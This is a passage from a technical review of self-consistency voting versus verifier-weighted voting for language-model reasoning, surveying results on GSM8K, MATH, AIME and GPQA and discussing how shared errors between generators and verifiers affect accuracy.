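In the last row, which has the strongest generator, taking the highest-scored solution (best-of-N) did 14.1 points worse than the plain vote, while using the same scores as vote weights did 2.3 points better. One overrated solution in a hundred can make best-of-N pick a wrong answer, but it hardly changes a sum over dozens of solutions. This is the result to expect if the argument from different evidence is right.

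The gain over the plain vote shrinks down the table, from 9.3 points to 7.6 and then 2.3, partly because the stronger generators leave fewer errors to correct. As a share of the vote's errors, the gains are about 12%, 20% and 12%, with no clear trend. Li and colleagues' full method had a larger gain of 5.6 points over ordinary self-consistency with code-davinci-002, but 3.3 of those points came from varying the prompts, which helps a plain vote just as well.

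The verifier needed little data. When Li and colleagues cut its training set from 1,000 questions to 250, the full method lost only about 2% in accuracy. The weighted vote still beat the plain one, while the verifier alone did much worse than the vote.

### Whether the scores reflect the reasoning

Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 70-billion-parameter model and 96 samples per problem. They set up the generator in seven ways, from putting a few examples in the prompt to reinforcement learning against a reward model. For all seven, the weighted vote's error rate was 4.7 to 13.6 percentage points lower than the plain vote's. For the generator fine-tuned on human-written solutions, the error rate fell from 22.3% to 14.8% with an ORM and to 14.1% with a PRM. With that generator, weighting beat choosing the highest-scored solution by only about 1 point, so most of the improvement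 came from having a good verifier.

Uesato and colleagues trained the PRM on only 1,560 human-labelled solutions. To get the most out of a small annotation budget, they took all of these from training problems on which the generator's majority answer was wrong, which are the cases a weighted vote is supposed to correct. The PRM still improved final answers by only 0.7 points over the ORM, or about 9 of the 1,319 test problems.

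Uesato and colleagues also provide the best early evidence that a verifier responds to the reasoning and doesn't just guess whether the answer is right. The ORM learned only from marks on final answers, yet its step-by-step predictions agreed more often with human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct (85%) than with labels for final-answer correctness (77%). A plausible reason is that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally and compare.

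Weighting votes by a verifier also reduced errors in reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 11.4% of those returned by the plain vote had a mistake in the working, compared with 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. A verifier that looked only at answers could not have produced this difference, since all of these solutions have the right answer. The exact rates are noisy because the annotators didn't always agree. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

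They also let the system decline to answer when the selected solution had a low score. Declining 30% of problems cut the error rate on answered problems from 14.1% to 2.7%. The remaining errors made up about 1.9% of the whole test set, so about 87% of all errors were among the 30% of problems with the lowest scores. On GSM8K, then, this verifier rarely gave a high score to a wrong answer. The errors that remain are the dangerous ones, because a score threshold at that level doesn't catch them.

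### Strong and weak verifiers on harder problems

Once verifiers became much stronger, a weighted vote did not always beat the verifier alone. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their models from GPT-4 and drew up to 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH-500. The plain vote solved 69.6% of the problems, best-of-N with an ORM 72.4%, and best-of-N with a PRM 78.2%. They also tried weighting the vote by the PRM's scores, but this "did not noticeably improve performance" over best-of-N. *Math-Shepherd* found that combining its PRM with voting helped on MATH but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, where the PRM alone was already very good.

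The PRM beat the plain vote by 8.6 points in Lightman and colleagues' test, so these results don't count against using a verifier. But they suggest that counting votes adds little once the verifier's scores are reliable enough. With a near-perfect verifier, votes are unnecessary, and they can only make the selection less accurate on problems where the generator is usually wrong.

With weaker verifiers, the vote count matters a lot. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes a way to train a PRM, which scores each step of a solution, without step labels. Two versions trained with different loss functions failed to beat the majority vote when their scores alone selected the solution. Both beat it when their scores weighted the votes, and the version trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss then did best of all the variants tested. That version used roughly a 39th of the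 computation that *Math-Shepherd* used for data collection and training. The last row of Li and colleagues' results shows the same pattern with different models and a different kind of verifier.

A more demanding test is whether a verifier still helps on problems harder than those it was trained on. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) using MATH, which has five difficulty levels. They trained generators and verifiers only on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on levels 4 and 5. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one, and that a verifier can check a hard solution one step at a time. The verifiers learned from a mixture of step labels and final-answer labels. All the models started from Llemma, an open model specialised in mathematics, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. This table shows the percentage of hard problems solved with 1,024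 samples per problem.

| Generator | Verifier | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 19.2 | 19.9 | 24.1 |
| 7B | 34B | 19.2 | 26.0 | 27.8 |
| 34B | 7B | 26.4 | 24.4 | 30.7 |
| 34B | 34B | 26.4 | 27.0 | 32.6 |

The weighted vote did best in every pairing, even though the verifiers were trained without labels for problems this hard. In the third row, the small verifier alone did worse than the unweighted vote, but using it to weight the vote added more than 4 points.

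The number of samples makes this stronger evidence than a comparison with eight samples would be, because with few samples a weighted vote can gain simply by breaking ties and settling close counts. For the 34B generator on hard problems, going from 256 to 1,024 samples raised the plain vote only from 26.1% to 26.4%, but raised the weighted vote from 30.5% to 32.6%. A 6-point lead with 1,024 samples is very unlikely to come from chance ties. It must come mostly from problems where the generator's most common answer is wrong and the verifier's scores are good enough to reverse the result.

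Sun and colleagues also concluded that weighting has a larger advantage on harder problems, but this is true only relative to the plain vote's accuracy, which is low on those problems. For the 34B pair, the gain over the plain vote was about the same on easy problems (5.9 points) and hard ones (6.2 points). For the 7B pair, it was larger on easy problems (6.4 points) than on hard ones (4.9 points).

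They noticed the conflict with Lightman and colleagues' result and suggested an explanation. Their base model was weaker and the problems were hard for it, so the verifier was less reliable, and picking the single highest-scoring answer exploited its mistakes. This fits the other evidence well, since a weighted vote has a large advantage over best-of-N with a mediocre verifier and none with a very good one.

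By 2024, some researchers considered the comparison with the plain vote mostly settled, and Wu and colleagues moved the plain vote's results to an appendix.

### A small verifier for competition problems

By 2025, much of the research interest had moved to generative verifiers, which write critiques of solutions. Montgomery and colleagues made the most developed recent case for weighting votes by a trained verifier. They argued that the computation used for critiques is usually better used to generate more solutions, and that a small model that only outputs a score is good enough if its scores are combined with the vote.

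Montgomery and colleagues started with 32,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection that runs from school exercises to olympiad questions. They had ten reasoning models write one solution each to every problem. They removed the long private reasoning that such models write before presenting a solution, so the verifier reads only the presented solution. They also discarded every problem on which all ten solutions were right or all ten were wrong, because those problems offer no right and wrong solutions to compare. They trained on the remaining 11,420 groups of solutions.

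The verifier itself is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with its text output replaced by a small network that puts out one number. Its training objective is a ranking loss. If $P$ is the set of correct solutions, $Q$ the set of incorrect ones and $r_i$ the raw score of solution $i$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in Q}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}(r^2),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

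The first term sums over every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, so a group with six correct and four incorrect solutions gives 24 pairs. A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum if its correct solution scores 2 higher than the incorrect one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The second term, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, keeps the scores from drifting far from zero.

Unlike the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary ORM, the ranking term in a ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 3 to every score in a group leaves it unchanged. But a weighted vote depends on the ratios between weights. Suppose the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns raw scores into weights. Raw scores of 1 and −1 then become .73 and .27, a ratio of 2.7, while raw scores of 4 and 2 become .98 and .88, a ratio of only 1.1. The ranking term is the same in both cases. Yet if the right answer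 has the higher score, a wrong answer with twice as many votes would lose in the first case and win in the second. Later work tries to learn the weighting function instead of using the scores directly.

Montgomery and colleagues used the scores in best-of-N, in a weighted vote and in the pessimistic rule, which lowers the mean score of an answer with few votes. With 32 samples, the penalty is .87 for an answer with one vote, .35 for four votes, .16 for ten and .10 for sixteen. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an answer with a single vote can't score above .13, so one overrated solution, the main danger in best-of-N, will almost never win.

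Between two common answers, on the other hand, the penalty hardly matters and the mean score decides. If a wrong answer has sixteen votes and a right one has ten, a weighted vote returns the right one only if its mean score is more than 1.6 times as high, whereas the pessimistic rule needs its mean score to be just .06 higher. With mean scores of .8 for the right answer and .7 for the wrong one, the weighted vote keeps the wrong majority and the pessimistic rule overturns it. If the verifier's preference were mistaken, the pessimistic rule would overturn a correct majority just as easily. As the number of samples grows, the penalty for any answer with a fixed share of the votes shrinks to zero, so the rule eventually picks the common answer with the highest mean score, however large the majority against it.

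Montgomery and colleagues tested the rules on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's solutions to four sets of questions: the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME, the mathematics part of LiveBench (a benchmark designed to keep out questions that models have seen in training), and GPQA (difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry). These are the percentages correct, with 32 samples for every rule.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
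|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic rule | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Both combined rules beat majority voting and best-of-N on all four sets. On the three mathematics sets, the verifier alone did worse than the majority vote, but combining it with the vote still improved accuracy. The gains on GPQA are surprising because the verifier was trained only on mathematics.

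The gains are small in absolute terms, though. Each AIME set has 30 problems, from two papers of 15, so an improvement of 2.2 points on AIME 2025 amounts to two thirds of a problem. Montgomery and colleagues give margins of error of about half a point, but these measure only the variation from drawing different sets of 32 solutions from the same pool for the same problems. A different exam could shift the result by more. The direction of the change is the same on every set, which is more convincing than any one of the numbers.

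The advantage persisted when the researchers varied the set-up. On AIME 2024, the combined rules led the plain vote by 2.2 to 5.6 points across sample counts from 2 to 128. Some of the lead at the low end is easy to get, because two samples that disagree are a tie, and any verifier better than chance will help break it. The lead also persisted for generators of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and when the researchers cut the generator's reasoning short. These results show no sign that the benefit fades as the generator improves. However, all four generators are far behind the best models of late 2026, and the size of the gain may not carry over.

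The verifier was not independent of the generator, since it started from the smallest model in the same family and its training data included solutions by the generator it later scored. The weighted vote still improved on the plain one. The close relationship may have helped, because the verifier had been trained on that generator's typical mistakes with the correct labels. Cobbe and colleagues had likewise found that a verifier did slightly better when it started as a copy of its generator.

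### The price of a critique

Montgomery and colleagues base much of their argument on how little computation and time their verifier needs. It adds 2% to the computation and even less to the waiting time. On a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, writing 32 solutions to an AIME problem took 1,434 seconds on average, and scoring them took 1.66. They compared it with Heimdall, a generative verifier that Shi and Jin trained from the 32-billion-parameter model that also served as the generator. Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to write two critiques of each solution, more than double the time needed to write the solutions.

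Given the same time per problem, the small verifier with a combined rule was more accurate than the generative verifier for any budget under 22.5 minutes. It led by 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes and by 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. By the paper's timings, a generative verifier that writes two critiques per solution needs nearly 14 minutes to handle one or two candidates, while the small verifier has time for sixteen. With only one candidate, there is nothing to select. On AIME 2025, a plain vote over 32 samples is 14.7 points better than a single sample, so most of the 15.3 points probably come from the additional samples and would go to any sensible voting rule.

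With large budgets the ranking reverses, because extra samples eventually add little and careful critiques then help more than additional votes. The case for a small verifier therefore applies to ordinary budgets. It doesn't show that the verifier's scores are as accurate as those of a model that works through each solution.

### Corrected and lost majorities

The weighted vote beats the plain vote on average in nearly all of these comparisons. But none of the accuracy figures above shows separately how many wrong majorities weighting corrects and how many right ones it overturns.

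With Uesato and colleagues' fine-tuned generator and the PRM, the plain vote got about 294 of 1,319 problems wrong and the weighted vote about 186, a net gain of 108. Weighting may have corrected 108 answers and lost none, for example, or corrected 150 and lost 42. In any case, it must have corrected at least 108 of the 294 wrong majorities, or 37%. The same calculation for the later experiments gives lower figures.

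| Experiment | Errors of the plain vote | Net gain from weighting | Minimum share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, GSM8K | 22.3% | 8.2 points | 37% |
| Sun and colleagues, 34B pair, hard MATH problems | 73.6% | 6.2 points | 8% |
| Montgomery and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 16.6% | 2.2 points | 13% |
| Montgomery and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 33.4% | 2.2 points | 7% |

The true shares could be much higher. On some problems no sample was correct, so no voting rule could have fixed the error. Each correct majority that weighting overturned also cancels out one correction, so the minimum doesn't count it. But the minimum for AIME 2025 is compatible with a verifier that fails to correct more than 90% of wrong majorities.

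Two verifiers with the same average gain can change the results of votes in quite different ways. One might make a few safe corrections in close votes. The other might correct many wrong answers but overturn almost as many right ones, which would make it a poor choice for anyone who has reason to trust the plain vote on most problems. To tell them apart, researchers would have to publish the results for each problem, or at least the number of reversals in each direction.

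An average also shows little about which mistakes the verifier lets through. Cobbe and colleagues print a GSM8K problem in which Bob divides 27,000 dollars among three schools to buy books at 500 dollars per hundred. Each school can buy 1,800 books. A fine-tuned 6B model divided 27,000 by 500, mistook the resulting 54 lots of a hundred for 54 single books, and answered 18. The 6B verifier ranked a hundred sampled solutions, and the one it put first made the same mistake and gave the same answer. Cobbe and colleagues picked their examples for variety, so this one can't show how common such cases are, and there may have been no correct solution among the hundred. If 18 was also the most common answer among them, weighting the votes by scores like these would have increased its lead.

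## The case for counting votes alone

The gains from weighting depend on trained verifiers, which usually require labelled solutions to similar problems. A plain vote needs no labels, training or second model. It also prevents one overrated solution from deciding the result, which can happen under best-of-N. Supporters of plain voting also argue that a verifier has little to correct when the vote is already accurate, and that the computation it uses could instead generate more samples.

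Montgomery and colleagues favour weighting but concede that large gains are hard to get, because a verifier has to agree with the majority when it is right and pick out a minority answer when it is wrong. Helping becomes harder as the generator improves. Suppose the vote is right on 90% of problems, and the correct answer appears among the samples on half of the rest. A verifier that overturns 5% of the correct majorities loses 4.5 points, so it has to correct nine in ten of the fixable errors to break even. If the vote is right on only 50% of problems and the other rates stay the same, the verifier loses 2.5 points and breaks even by correcting one fixable error in ten.

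In 2024, reward models seemed to have much the same limit as the vote. Brown and colleagues found that both methods stopped improving after roughly a hundred samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept rising. Extra samples did help where a program could check each attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with test suites, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The difficulty in mathematics was recognising a correct solution, and the reward models of the time didn't remove it. This is weak support for counting alone, since the vote stopped improving too, and Sun and colleagues' weighted vote was still improving between 256 and 1,024 samples.

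### Process reward models against eight votes

Better evidence came from Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, who were trying to build good PRMs. They collected about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and used sampled completions to label every step, as in *Math-Shepherd*. They trained one PRM on hard labels, one on soft labels, and one on the human labels in PRM800K. They then drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks and compared the majority vote with best-of-8, which ranked solutions by the product of their step scores. The table gives the percentages correct, with the last two columns for PRMs the team later trained on filtered labels.

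| Benchmark | Majority vote | Human labels | Hard labels | Soft labels | Filtered, 7B | Filtered, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| MATH | 87.1 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Minerva Math | 41.2 | 37.1 | 40.1 | 37.9 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| GaoKao 2023 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 74.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.4 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
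| College Math | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| MMLU STEM | 73.8 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 81.1 |
| Average | 66.2 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 69.3 |

The first three PRMs averaged 0.7 to 1.8 points less than the vote. Seven PRMs released by other groups also scored lower than the vote, averaging 61.6% to 64.9%.

Much of the deficit comes from two benchmarks, Minerva Math and MMLU STEM. On the other five, the PRM trained on human labels averaged 69.3% and the vote 69.7%. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, ran a similar comparison without those two benchmarks. They used twelve PRMs, two of them their own, to score one shared set of solutions from the same generator, and took the lowest step score instead of the product. Nine PRMs averaged above the vote's 68.7%, by at most 1.4 points, one tied with it, and two were 0.4 points below it. On most of these benchmarks,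 counting eight votes was about as accurate as choosing by an ordinary PRM and required no extra computation.

### Why labels from sampled completions fell short

Zhang and colleagues blamed the labels, which estimate whether a solution can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. They measured the effect on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error, if there is one. A PRM's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on flawless ones. The PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5, and the two trained on sampled completions scored 40.2 each, despite being trained on more data. On the OlympiadBench problems, the hard-label PRM located the first error in only 13.2% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in 72% of the flawless ones.

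Ding and colleagues used the same human-marked solutions to find where the labels go wrong. On questions that the completing model seldom solves, it often fails even when it starts from sound steps, so the method marks those steps as errors. A strong model can also recover from a false step, in which case the label places the error too late. The labels were most accurate on questions the completing model usually got right. This limits their use for correcting votes, because wrong majorities occur on the questions a model usually gets wrong.

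A second problem was that four of the released PRMs gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step normally contains the answer, so these PRMs were largely scoring the answer and not the working. The vote already reflects eight attempts at the answer, so a verifier that mainly scores the answer probably adds less to the vote than one that scores the reasoning.

To fix this, the team kept a training solution only if the sampled completions and a 72-billion-parameter language model acting as judge agreed on where its first error was. This discarded at least half of the data. Both PRMs trained on the remainder beat the vote on all seven benchmarks, the 7B model by 1.4 points on average and the 72B model by 3.1. Coverage averaged 74.7%, so the larger PRM closed more than a third of the gap between the vote and the best possible selection.

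The 7B PRM's lead over the vote disappeared in two other tests. With solutions from a 72B generator, it averaged 69.9% against the vote's 70.2%. With 64 samples from the original generator, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, it averaged 56.1% against 56.3%. A different benchmark accounts for each loss. In the first test, the PRM was ahead on five of seven benchmarks but trailed by 8.5 points on MMLU STEM. In the second, it was ahead on four of six but trailed by 10 points on the 2023 AMC, a US competition paper. The 72B PRM beat the vote in both tests.

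Prompting a large model to act as the verifier also gave mixed results. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the eight solutions one at a time and the team chose the one with the highest share of steps it marked correct, accuracy was 65.5%, below the vote. When it compared solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament, accuracy was 66.6%.

All of these tests use best-of-N, so they show that a mediocre verifier choosing alone is no better than counting votes, but not that its scores are useless as weights. Two of the released PRMs that lost most heavily, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, use the training method from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. That paper found that weighting votes by such scores did improve the result.

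### Spending the same computation on more votes

A fair comparison also has to count what the verifier costs. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, did this for generative verifiers, with the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, writing both the solutions and the critiques. If each of $S$ solutions gets $V$ critiques, and a critique is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

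$$C = S\,(1+\lambda V)$$

With $\lambda=2$, writing four solutions and 32 critiques of each takes as much computation as writing 260 solutions. Earlier studies compared the two methods at the same number of solutions, which makes the verifier look efficient because it leaves out the computation used for critiques. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, best-of-N with 32 critiques per solution matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions, but needed 8 times as much computation once the critiques were included.

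The multiple varied a lot between settings. The table shows the computation that verification needed to match the vote's best accuracy, and the computation it used to reach the further gain that Singhi and colleagues report.

| Model | Problems | To match the vote | Reported gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8%, at 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | accuracy nearly doubled, at 256× |
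| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4%, at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4× | 1.7%, at 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5%, at 16× |

At most compute budgets, then, adding votes worked better than adding verification. At the largest budgets verification did better in every setting, because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Verification helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the top difficulty level of MATH. Even when verification was worth using, most of any increase in compute was still best used to generate solutions. The best number of solutions grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of critiques per solution as $C^{0.39}$, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

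The multiples may be smaller for current models. Fine-tuning a small verifier cut the computation it needed by up to a factor of 16, and Singhi and colleagues expect critiques to become more compute-efficient as models get better at checking. More importantly, the argument doesn't apply to verifiers that only output a score. Montgomery and colleagues' small model added 2% to the computation, and using its scores as weights still improved the vote on AIME.

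### One model with reasoning on and off

The vote depends on wrong samples disagreeing with each other, and reasoning models seem to disagree less when they are wrong. Comparing different models makes it hard to tell whether reasoning is the cause, because they also differ in size, training data and much else. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, an open-weight family whose models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Switching between the two modes changes only a setting in the prompt and leaves the weights the same.

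The full study has eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode as one, and 1,171 problems from MATH-500, AIME, AMC and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Eight samples per problem make 74,944 in all. For each problem with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi computed the probability that two of them, picked at random, have the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, this is

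$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Six wrong samples score 0.4 if they split 4, 1 and 1 among three answers, and 1 if they all give the same answer. The next table gives the average scores for the three mathematics sets and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct.

| Problems | Model | Wrong answers coincide, reasoning on | Reasoning off | Fewer than half correct, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
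|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | .509 | .379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | .487 | .297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | .263 | .141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | .193 | .096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | .253 | .218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC | 32B | .594 | .163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |

Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all six rows, and in all four comparisons on the multiple-choice sets. However, the reasoning mode makes fewer mistakes, so its average comes from fewer and probably harder problems, which could explain the difference. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 25 problems with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes had at least two errors. One comparison had too few such problems, and the other nine all showed an increase, with a median of .124. Most of the individual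 differences are too uncertain to be conclusive on their own (only four of the nine confidence intervals exclude zero), but the consistency across two model sizes and five benchmarks is hard to attribute to chance.

When reasoning models make mistakes, more of those mistakes agree. This should make voting less useful for them, but the overall figures hardly show it. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight recovered about a quarter of the remaining errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Reasoning also leaves far fewer problems where the vote depends on how the errors are spread, which are those with fewer than half of the samples correct. Their share fell by a factor of 2.7 on average.

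### Confidence weights from the generator itself

Althoubi also tested whether weighting votes by a model's own signs of confidence could improve the result. These signs included the probability of the answer, the length of the solution, the number of hedging words such as "maybe", and the output of a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Six weighting methods each used one kind of signal, and a seventh combined all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this gave 280 combinations. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than the plain majority vote. Before correction, five reached the usual 5% significance level, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

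These tests had little power to find an improvement, however. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, which leaves fewer than four differing problems per combination on average. With four such problems, an exact test can't reach the 5% level even if the weighted vote is right every time. When the two votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Its average gain was 0.15 points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on AIME. The more informative finding is therefore that these weights almost never changed the result.

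This is partly because agreement already contains most of the information in the other signals. When Althoubi fitted the combined score on MATH-500 and applied it to the other four benchmarks, it predicted correctness no better than agreement alone. Some signals were also unstable. For Qwen3-8B, the answer's probability had a positive weight in the combined score with reasoning off but a negative weight with reasoning on, because greater confidence in the final answer was then associated with more errors.

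All 280 combinations take their weights from the generator's own signals. The results fit Wang and colleagues' early finding that a model's probabilities for its solutions didn't improve voting, but they don't show whether a trained reward model would. A reward model learns from labels what wrong solutions look like, and the generator's confidence may lack that information. The study scored an external reward model for comparison with the signals but didn't include it in the 280 voting tests.

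### When the consensus is wrong

The main objection to counting votes alone is that a vote can't correct a wrong consensus, so its accuracy can't exceed Bay and Yearick's modal ceiling. In practice, it matters how often the consensus is wrong and how easy the error is to notice.

Voting now rarely picks a wrong answer on MATH-500. With reasoning on, a vote over eight samples from either Qwen3 model was wrong on 3% to 4% of problems. On AIME, the same models got fewer than half of their samples right on 14% to 17% of problems, and a wrong answer can win the vote on many of those.

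Voting does worse on hard science questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 samples per question from two small non-reasoning models on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were mostly small and the gains large. On a question where a model gives the right answer 20% of the time but favors a wrong one, a large vote can lose at most 20 points. If the right answer is the most common at 40%, the vote can gain up to 60.

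In Bahuguna's data, a wrong consensus often looked no weaker than a right one, which makes such errors hard for a user to spot. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried accepting the result of eight samples when at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise voting with 64. This saved samples but didn't improve accuracy. Samples that disagreed with the majority were also highly confident in a later run with Qwen, where a typical one gave its own option letter a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next-best letter.

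Larger models have the same problem. In an audit by Kaihua Ding that Althoubi summarises, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some of that agreement came from the order of the options, since shuffling them cut majority-vote accuracy from 50% to 29%. Open-answer mathematics problems have no options to shuffle, so these rates probably overstate the risk there.

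In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined where the agreement on wrong answers comes from. They took several separate runs of the vote on each question, with 32 samples per run, and used all but one to estimate how often the model gives each wrong answer. They then simulated independent samples with those frequencies and compared the agreement with that of the remaining run, looking only at runs where the vote was wrong. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both AIME and GPQA Diamond. A stable preference for particular wrong answers is thus enough to explain how firm the consensus was, and a second run of the same vote is likely to repeat the mistake.

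For GPT-4.1, a fixed preference explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. Allowing the preferences to vary from run to run more than accounted for the rest. Those runs came from Kaihua Ding's data. Students collected them separately without recording the exact model version, so some of the variation may come from how they collected the data.

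## The case that shared errors decide the outcome

A generator's stable preference for particular wrong answers is enough to explain most cases in which its samples agree on a wrong answer. Some researchers conclude that whether to weight votes or just count them depends on whether the verifier shares that preference. On this view, a verifier's accuracy on its own generator's mistakes matters more than its average accuracy, since those are the mistakes it will have to judge. A verifier that catches 95% of the errors in a benchmark is of little use if its generator constantly makes the other 5%.

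A model can usually be right when it prefers its own solution and still fail to reject most of its wrong ones. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 language models compare their own MATH-500 solutions with those of seven other models. The prompts didn't identify the writers, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. On problems where exactly one of the two solutions was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose that solution 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model seldom failed on problems that the others solved.

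A similar concern arises in reinforcement learning, where a verifier's verdicts are the reward for training a model. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites evidence that systematic false accepts can make training stall or collapse, and that the pattern of the errors, rather than their overall rate, determines which happens.

### Checking by solving the problem again

The argument is easiest to see for a verifier that solves the problem itself and accepts a solution if the answers match. If the verifier reaches answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$, then it accepts solutions that end in $a$ at that rate, so $r(a)=q(a)$. With many samples, the weighted vote returns

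$$\arg\max_a\; p(a)\,q(a)$$

If the verifier is the generator itself, $q=p$ and the vote maximises $p(a)^2$, which always gives the same winner as the plain count but makes the result look more certain. With $p(w)=.5$ and $p(c)=.3$, the wrong answer's share of the two answers' combined total rises from 62.5% to 73.5%.

Suppose two other verifiers each solve this problem correctly 60% of the time. The first gives the generator's wrong answer $w$ 20% of the time and spreads its other errors over different answers. The totals are .18 for $c$ and .10 for $w$, so weighting corrects the majority vote. The second gives $w$ every time it is wrong, so the totals are .18 for $c$ and .20 for $w$, and $w$ wins. The two verifiers are equally accurate, so the outcomes differ only because the second verifier's errors match the generator's more often.

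Real verifiers also read the working, so they can do better than this. But a second attempt by the same model often repeats the first mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six models that answer questions about medical images. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, the new answer matched the old one or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Reading an image is different from doing algebra, so the rate may not carry over to mathematics.

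### Routes to shared errors

A generator and a verifier could come to share errors in several ways:

- **A common base model.** Researchers have shown that related models give the same wrong answers more often than unrelated ones.
- **Common training data.** This is a plausible reason why unrelated models agree on wrong answers too, but it remains a conjecture.
- **A preference for familiar reasoning.** Verifiers do accept more wrong solutions when these resemble their own. Whether the resemblance is the cause is in dispute.
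- **Step labels made from the generator's own completions.** As Ding and colleagues found, these labels are least accurate on questions the completing model seldom solves. That the faults teach a PRM to accept its generator's favourite mistakes is a conjecture.

A common origin for the generator and verifier isn't always harmful, as Montgomery and colleagues showed with their trained verifier. But that verifier had learned from correct labels on the generator's mistakes, and a model that is only prompted to check a solution hasn't had that training.

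### Self-checks, same-family checks and cross-family checks

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared prompted verifiers by their relation to the generator. They used 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, of which 16 were base models and 21 were post-trained, meaning trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The nine benchmarks were GSM8K, AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, four multiple-choice sets on science, social science and common sense, and three kinds of generated problem (Sudoku, matrix multiplication and logical formulas).

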